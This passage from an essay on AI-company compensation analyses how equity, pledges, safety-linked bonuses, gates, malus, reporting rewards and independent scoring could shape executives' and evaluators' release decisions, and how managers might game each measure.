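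All of these decisions were public, so a company could get credit for them. Most decisions that affect safety are never announced. An evaluator may decide whether an odd result deserves another week, or a manager may drop a test that always passes. The extra week costs money but earns the company no credit with customers. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, more than two dozen people spoke to Axios in November about unreleased models that were hard to control, and some employees said they feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The staff may know more about the unannounced decisions, but their accounts are anonymous and hard to check.

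### Interview questions and pledges

Anthropic has tried to address the problem in hiring. Its culture interviews include a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its share price, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Amodei had reportedly questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

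Accounts of the question differ. A former employee told Axios that interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script, and other candidates remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees disputed that the question was part of the process, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's mission vs profit test*. One anonymous candidate wrote that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

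Candidates can rehearse a question like this once they know about it. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some already spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews. Suppose half of all candidates would accept losing their shares, and all of them say so. If 80% of the others give the same answer because they know what the interviewer wants, about 56% of those who pass will be sincere. The question would have raised the proportion of sincere candidates by only six percentage points, and the only people it rejected would be those who honestly admitted that they cared about money.

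A candidate may answer sincerely and later change her mind, because she has no shares to lose when she answers. Three years later she may have $5 million in equity, a mortgage and children at an expensive school. The question may still be useful as a warning to new staff that the company might sacrifice the value of their shares, which could make them less resentful if it does.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Amodei's stated reason was that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society", so the founders may not have intended the pledge to improve their judgement about risk.

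A pledge to give away shares reduces a holder's personal gain from a dangerous release, but it reduces her loss in the same proportion. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of destroying the firm, a manager with $3 million in shares gained $267,000 on average. If she had pledged 80% of her shares, she would still gain $53,400 for herself, so money alone would lead her to approve the release.

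The pledge helps if she has other reasons to refuse, such as her conscience or reputation. If she doesn't care what happens to the donated money, she would refuse if she thought a disaster would be as bad for her as losing another $5.3 million, compared with $26.7 million without the pledge. If she cares about the donations as much as her own wealth, the pledge changes nothing, because a higher share price means more money for the causes she supports. Donors also remain exposed to the share price until they hand over or sell their shares, and the founders' pledge lets them keep their voting power until then.

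The Anthropic employee who played down the effect of equity had made a legally binding promise to give half of their own to charity, and admitted that the equity was still a source of bias. But the employee thought their own shares added little to that bias, because colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes. By this reasoning, an evaluator who cares about the same causes but is paid only in cash would still want the share price to rise, because her colleagues' donations depend on it.

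## Designs a board could adopt, and how each could be gamed

An executive who puts the mission first, or who has pledged most of her shares to charity, can still gain from a release she ought to delay. A board that wants to change this has to add new terms to her pay, and most such terms depend on some measure of safety. The table lists six measures a board could use, how people might game each one, and a check that would catch them.

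| Measure | How people could game it | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Leave incidents out of the log, or record them as harmless quirks | An outside team compares the log with a random sample of the models' activity records |
| Evaluation scores | Tune the model to the test, or test it half-heartedly | A separate team runs tests the developers haven't seen, on the version the company will release |
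| Time taken to fix reported flaws | Close reports without fixing the flaw, or fix only the easy ones | Whoever reported the flaw confirms the repair, and the board looks at the slowest cases |
| Compliance with the frontier safety framework | Loosen the thresholds or make the wording vaguer | The board scores the year against the text in force when the year began |
| Outside auditors' findings | Choose a lenient auditor or withhold documents | Someone other than management picks the auditor, who publishes any refusal |
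| Staff surveys | Press staff for good answers, or ask them after the critics have left | An outsider runs the survey anonymously and includes people who left that year |

### Weak points in the measures

Some good safety practices make poor pay targets. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. The experts rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information highest, with 70% to 91% agreeing that these would work, depending on the type of risk. A bonus for a low incident count would discourage that reporting.

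A safety measure can improve because a company detects less harm, as happened at Meta. Companies report online child sexual abuse material to an American clearing house, and Meta made 85% of those reports in 2023. In 2024 it began encrypting messages end to end, which stops the company from reading them, and it made 6.9 million fewer reports than the year before, according to Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026). A bonus for fewer reports would have paid out, though the abuse may not have declined.

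An evaluation score can improve because developers trained the model on similar questions. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests from a set its developers know, but only 85% from a fresh set. The 13-point gap roughly measures how far they tuned the model to the test, so the board should base pay on the fresh set. Tests for dangerous abilities can also miss them, because a team that makes little effort to get a model to do something dangerous will usually report that the model can't do it. The separate team running these tests therefore needs enough time and computing power to try hard.

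Average repair times can also mislead. If a team fixes 90 easy flaws within a day and leaves ten serious ones open for a year, its median repair time is at most one day. The board could instead tie pay to the share of serious flaws fixed within 30 days, provided that someone outside the team decides which flaws are serious.

A board could tie pay to compliance with the company's safety framework, but that target is easy to meet if the framework requires little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, so they could skip those actions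 and still comply. The scores don't measure whether companies followed their frameworks.

Some developers have weakened their safety commitments without clearly explaining why, and several have measured risk relative to their competitors. An executive at one of those companies could follow a rival in lowering standards and still receive a full compliance score. Scoring executives against the commitments in force on 1 January prevents this within a single year. Over several years, the board would also need a public log of every change and the reason for it.

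A board could pay a bonus for a clean safety audit, but auditors can judge only what the company lets them see. Brundage et al. (2026) warn that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. The bonus would give managers a reason to limit auditors' access. The board could remove that reason by counting a refusal to provide a document as a bad finding.

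Staff survey scores can improve when unhappy people leave. If 80 of 100 employees feel free to raise concerns and half of the other 20 resign, the score rises from 80% to 89% even though nobody has changed their mind.

A board can make gaming harder by pairing measures so that cheating on one lowers the score on the other. For example, it could reward fast repairs but deduct money for every flaw that reappears when an independent team retests it.

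### A weighted safety target

The simplest design gives safety a fixed weight in the annual bonus, say 25%. Executives can then make up for poor safety with good financial results. If they score zero on safety and 150% on everything else, the bonus still pays 112.5% of its target. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them prevents this. A safety score of 60% and a financial score of 150% would produce a bonus of 90% of target.

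Boards can also undermine a weighted target by making it easy to meet, as they seem to have done with many ESG targets. Publishing the target in advance, alongside several years of past results, would let outsiders see whether it required any improvement.

The closest real proposal concerns Meta, which develops AI models and runs Facebook and Instagram. In May 2026 its shareholders voted on a resolution asking the compensation committee to report on whether it could tie senior executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact, a shareholder adviser, filed it for the finance executive Lisette Cooper. Thirteen faith-based and institutional investors joined her, according to PR Newswire (2026). Two juries had found against Meta that March, and one ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety.

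Meta's bonus plan shows that an unweighted target can have little effect on pay. The 2025 plan listed four priorities, including progress on "societal issues", but assigned them no weights. According to Proxy Impact, Meta justified that year's bonuses by citing growth in revenue and users, the launch of wearable devices and its AI programme, without mentioning societal issues. The board opposed the resolution, saying that the existing pay structure already supported the company's priorities, that the committee was best placed to design it and that the report was unnecessary.

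Proxy Impact argued that Meta already has the data for a pay target, such as harassment reports and removals of underage accounts. But either figure could change for good or bad reasons. Removals of underage accounts might rise because Meta enforces its age limit better, or because more children have signed up. Proxy Impact also overstates the research on when such targets work by calling it "unambiguous", although the evidence on carbon emissions favours specific and measurable targets.

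The proposal would also have competed with much larger rewards. On the day of the second verdict, Meta filed a plan offering executives awards of up to $900 million, which pay in full only if the company's value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. A safety target worth $500,000 a year would pay $2.5 million over five years, less than 0.3% of the largest award.

No shareholder resolution from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a developer to tie pay to catastrophic risks from AI. Some boards have instead tied pay to adopting AI. Haggerty describes an industrial company that replaced the ESG component of its bonus with one for AI adoption, weighted at roughly 5%.

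### A gate on the whole award

A gate can put far more money at risk than a weighted target. An executive might hold $40 million in equity. If her company's framework required another two months of tests before a release, and the delay cut the share price by 5%, she would lose $2 million. If she skipped the tests and the board noticed, she would lose a $300,000 safety bonus but still be $1.7 million better off.

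Suppose the board also decides that she will receive none of her yearly $10 million grant if she breaks the framework. Let p be the chance that the board detects the breach and cancels the grant. Skipping the tests costs her p × $10 million on average and saves her $2 million. She has a financial reason to wait if p is more than 20%.

In general, a gate works if

pG > sE

where G is the value of the gated award, E is the value of her other equity and s is the fraction by which a delay would cut the share price. The required chance depends heavily on her stake:

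| Her other equity | Gated award | Cost of a 5% fall | Chance of losing the award must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $80 million | $10 million | $4 million | 40% |
| $200 million | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $40 million | $5 million | $2 million | 40% |

At $200 million, even certain punishment would only match what an executive gains by rushing. One of Anthropic's co-founders holds about 240 million shares and would lose almost $1 billion if the offering price fell 5%, which no yearly grant could offset.

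The board's willingness to cancel the grant matters as much as the grant's size. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone discovers the breach. If a firm board then cancels the grant 80% of the time, the overall chance of losing it is 40%, which is enough to deter her from skipping the tests. If a weaker board cancels it only 30% of the time, the overall chance is 15%, so she expects to lose $1.5 million and still gains by skipping the tests. The weaker board would need to gate more than $13.3 million to deter her.

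These figures leave out several things that could change her decision:

- If the grant is a fixed number of shares, a delay would cut its value too, and the required chance would rise from 20% to 25%.
- If the share price regains half its loss before she can sell, the delay costs her only $1 million and the required chance falls to 10%.
- If a careful executive also has a 10% chance of losing the grant, because the board makes mistakes, a careless one must have more than a 30% chance. Only the difference between them gives her a reason to take care.

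An executive with $10 million at stake has a strong reason to hide a breach. She might ask a subordinate to approve the release, or keep a bad test result from the board. Independent information is therefore more important for a gate than for a small bonus.

A gate can also stop deterring breaches partway through the year. If an executive breaks the rules in January and knows she has lost the whole grant, the gate gives her no reason to avoid breaking them again in June. The board could divide the grant into four quarterly parts, each with its own gate. But she would then risk only $2.5 million each time, and in the example the chance of punishment needed to deter her would rise to 80%. It might be better to cancel the whole grant for a breach she concealed and a quarter of it for one she reported promptly.

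Directors may be reluctant to impose a penalty that large. A gate written into the contract would prevent the kind of after-the-fact decision that Transocean's committee made, but directors could still find that no breach had occurred.

### Rewards for reporting problems

A board could pay people for reporting problems rather than punish them for breaches. For example, a developer might pay $5,000 for any report that an independent panel judges useful and up to $100,000 for one that changes a release decision. Unlike a bonus for having few incidents, this gives staff a reason to record them.

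If a panel pays staff for reporting flaws, they could game it by filing trivial reports, splitting one flaw across several reports, or planting flaws to report. The panel can discourage the first two by basing payment on how serious the underlying flaw is, however many reports describe it. To discourage planting, it should not pay people for reporting problems in their own work. They should still be able to report their own mistakes without penalty, or they might conceal them.

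The reward also has to outweigh what a person risks by speaking up. Suppose an engineer has $1.5 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 10% chance that her managers will find a reason to dismiss her if she reports a problem. Her expected loss is $150,000, more than the largest reward. Koch (2026), whose organisation helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing.

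A board could protect employees who report safety problems more cheaply than by raising the reward. It could promise that anyone dismissed within two years of making a report will keep vesting until the panel has reviewed the dismissal. Some employees might then file weak reports when they expect to lose their jobs, so the promise should cover only reports the panel has accepted.

### Deferral with malus for named breaches

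Malus is easier to apply after a breach than after harm, because the records of a release can show within weeks whether someone skipped a test. The board should therefore list the breaches that cancel deferred pay, such as:

- releasing a model before the required tests are complete
- withholding a test result from the safety committee
- raising a risk threshold after seeing a model's results
- switching off monitoring without approval
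- failing to record who approved a release, and why

The last item deals with managers who respond to malus by keeping fewer documents, because a missing record would itself be a breach.

Most frameworks are too vague for a pay contract to refer only to "a breach of the framework." Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measurable sign of danger with a measurable safeguard, so that reaching the danger threshold automatically requires the company to meet the safeguard threshold. A pay contract could use the same pairs. For instance, if a model passes a stated test of hacking ability, the contract could bar the executive from releasing it until outside testers have spent a stated number of hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards.

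California's SB 53 gives executives a weak version of this incentive. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The company would presumably pay the fine, and the maximum is half of what the executive in the example would personally save by avoiding the delay.

The payment schedule also affects how much a company can cancel. If it pays a $4 million award in four equal annual instalments and discovers a breach after 30 months, it can cancel only the remaining $2 million. If the whole award falls due at the end of the fourth year, it can cancel all $4 million, but staff would lose more if the board cancelled the award by mistake.

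An executive who leaves may still escape malus if her new employer buys out her deferred pay. Her old employer can't prevent this, but it could require her to report any such payment, and a rule covering all developers could allow the replacement pay to be cancelled too.

### Holding shares after leaving

A board could require executives to keep half their shares for three years after they leave. Suppose the executive with $40 million approves a reckless release, resigns six months later and must keep $20 million in shares. If the harm emerges in her second year away and the price falls by 60%, she loses $12 million. Without the rule, she could have sold all her shares before the price fell.

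Barring executives from selling their shares for three years would reduce the pressure to avoid short delays, because they would have little reason to care about a price fall that lasts three months. The rule wouldn't help if a delay made the company lose its lead permanently.

She could get around the rule by hedging or borrowing against the shares. Anthropic already bans both, but an employer has little power over someone who has left. An independent custodian could hold the shares until the three years are over, which would stop her from borrowing against them. A private bet that pays out if the company's value falls would be harder to detect.

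Longer holding periods could also make former staff less willing to speak out. A researcher who leaves with $5 million in shares that she can't sell would lose money if her warning lowered the price. The rule should therefore apply only to executives who approve releases, and contracts should bar the company from cancelling anyone's shares for criticising it.

### Cash for risk evaluators

A board that pays risk evaluators in cash instead of equity must also keep that cash from tracking the share price. If the company raises an evaluator's salary each year to match her colleagues' equity gains, she still profits when the share price rises. The company could instead tie her raises to pay at large technology companies, so that its own valuation hardly affects her salary.

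Career moves could have a similar effect. An evaluator who hopes to join a product team next year and receive a large grant of shares has a reason to please its managers now. The company could make her wait a year after her last evaluation before she receives any equity. A long wait would discourage good engineers from becoming evaluators, so the board might pay evaluators a higher salary.

Managers could also avoid the rule by giving the real decisions to people who don't count as evaluators. To prevent this, the board could define evaluators by what they do, covering anyone who can change a test's design, edit its results or approve a release based on them. Evaluators who already own shares would need to sell them and move the proceeds into a diversified fund, with the sale dates set in advance so that nobody could trade on test results.

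A commenter on Adam Scholl's post *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* suggested that AI companies pay in equity because they lack cash. This may be true of a small developer, but Anthropic could easily pay a few dozen evaluators from its cash reserves.

### Vesting and sales during a delay

A delay can hurt staff by stopping them from selling shares as well as by lowering the share price. OpenAI has postponed its listing, a decision Altman attributed to safety concerns, according to WYSO, so anyone counting on a public market to sell shares has to wait longer. A board can reduce these losses by promising that if the company delays a release for safety reasons, vesting will continue and planned tender offers will go ahead. It can also extend options that would otherwise expire.

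The company could go further and guarantee the price at which employees sell. Suppose an employee with 1,000 vested shares plans to sell 200 of them at $300, and a delayed release cuts the price to $285. Guaranteeing the old price would cost the company $3,000 for her, or $3 million for a thousand people like her. She would still lose $12,000 on paper on the 800 shares she kept. The guarantee therefore mainly helps employees who need money soon, such as those buying a house. These employees may be among the most eager for a release to go ahead.

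Managers could abuse these promises by blaming safety when a product is late for other reasons. The problem is worst if the people who decide on the delay also benefit, so the price guarantee should exclude executives. Performance awards with deadlines have the same problem. If a chief executive must reach a revenue target by December, the scorer rather than the chief executive should decide whether a safety delay justifies moving the date.

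### Who should score

All seven designs depend on someone deciding whether a breach, a flaw or a delay was real. Directors usually decide this, but many own shares, as the chair of Anthropic's compensation committee does. Those directors could lose money if publicly punishing an executive for a safety breach lowered the share price.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on part of the job. It has four members and can ask the company to delay a release until safeguards are in place, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but only observes meetings of the for-profit's board. The other three members also sit on OpenAI's board. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

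Some companies would have to decide who is responsible for safety before they could appoint a scorer. Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from its audit committee's duties in October 2025, according to SHARE, a Canadian group that works with investors. The investors it represents say that no committee is now clearly responsible for these risks, including those from AI. Below board level, Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks included no role for internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

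One solution is to separate fact-finding from scoring. Outside evaluators would establish what happened, for example whether the required tests were complete when the company released a model. A safety committee paid only in cash would then set the score. The compensation committee could lower the resulting payment but not raise it. Anthropic's trustees, who already receive only cash, could set the score if they had staff and access to the records.

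The evaluators would need evidence that managers hadn't summarised for them, including raw test results, a record of who approved each release, every change to the framework and a random sample of the models' activity. They should also interview people who have left the company. Dario Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, which would give them much of this material. Fixed contracts that the company couldn't end early would make the evaluators less dependent on its goodwill.

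A board could also check its own scoring of executives against the grades an independent panel gives developers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A developer might improve its grade by publishing more documents, so the index would be a poor basis for pay. But a board that gave its executives full marks for safety while the developer's grade fell would have to explain why.

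Trout proposes that insurers could also watch for breaches, but notes that critics have documented insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. An insurer may also have no reason to watch if it doesn't cover the harm. A Delaware court ruled in March 2026 that Meta's insurers didn't have to defend the company against child-safety claims, because the claims arose from deliberate design choices.

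### Founders who control the votes

Shareholders can rarely force a founder to accept any of these designs. According to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, only 3.4% of the votes at Meta supported the child-safety pay resolution. Support would have been 11.1% without the votes of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who holds shares with ten votes each.

His control therefore doesn't explain the whole defeat. Proxy Impact reports that earlier child-safety resolutions at Meta won between 54% and 59% of the independent vote each year from 2021 to 2024. Shareholders may have objected to using pay for this purpose, or become less willing to support social proposals in general. *ESG and Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2026* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that proposals in favour of ESG action averaged about 13.3% support across all companies in the 2026 season up to the end of May, and that none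 passed.

Mark Zuckerberg's votes defeated a resolution to let Meta's shareholders vote on executive pay every year. It received 27.1% of the votes, but would have received 87.3% without his. Meta's next vote on executive pay is due in 2028, according to PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta*. Alphabet holds one every three years, according to a resolution published by the investor coalition ICCR (2026). Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also control most of the votes.

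Shareholders may lose even this route. They submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 a year earlier (EIN Presswire, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026), and the SEC has moved to rescind Rule 14a-8, which gives them the right to put proposals on a company's ballot. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urges Congress to oppose the change. Shareholder proposals don't bind companies but can still put pressure on them (Attanayake, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, 2026).

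A founder may have no pay to make conditional on safety. Mark Zuckerberg receives a $1 salary, no bonus and no equity awards, so he could lose only shares he already owns. An equivalent design for a founder would place some of those shares with an independent trustee, who would give them away after a specified breach.

Under the gate formula, if a delay would cut the share price by 5% and a breach has a 20% chance of being detected and punished, the founder must put a quarter of her shares at risk, whatever their value. If the chance is 50%, a tenth is enough. An Anthropic co-founder would have to risk about $5 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second. Someone who had already pledged to give away most of her shares might accept such terms, but the threat would also deter her less, because charity would receive the money anyway. The threat would be stronger if the trustee chose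 the recipients.

### Rivals, conscience and excuses

Boards fear that strict terms will drive staff to competitors. A good safety gate would cost careful people much less than careless ones. If careful executives wrongly lose a $10 million grant 2% of the time, the gate costs them $200,000 a year on average, which the company could add to their salaries. An executive who expects a 30% chance of losing the grant would expect to lose $3 million on average. She would have more reason to move to a rival without a gate, and her employer might be better off without her. But if the board often punishes people by mistake, careful executives will leave too.

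Financial penalties may also weaken moral restraint, because people who once refused to do something on principle may start to treat the penalty as the price of doing it. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for lateness, and kept doing so after the centres dropped it. An executive who faces a $300,000 penalty might similarly decide that skipping a test is worth the money. A larger penalty makes that less attractive, but the board should also keep consequences that executives can't pay to avoid, such as dismissal.

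Incentives could do more harm among evaluators, many of whom presumably chose the work because they care about the danger. Paying them for each finding might lead them to see warnings as a source of income. A flat salary, with public recognition for good catches, avoids this. The encouragement letters in the factory experiment suggest that recognition can influence behavior without a payment, at least for simple work.

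Finally, a company can cite safety to excuse a delay it wants for other reasons. Critics described Amodei's November announcement as an attempt to build a "moat" against competitors, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, an automated summary of a Breitbart article. Pay terms can make a false excuse less profitable, though they can't show what he intended. Before any delay that protects staff pay, the company could give the scorer a written account of the problem, the test the model must pass and the date of the next review. If several such delays in a row ended with nothing fixed or learned, the scorer could stop accepting new ones.
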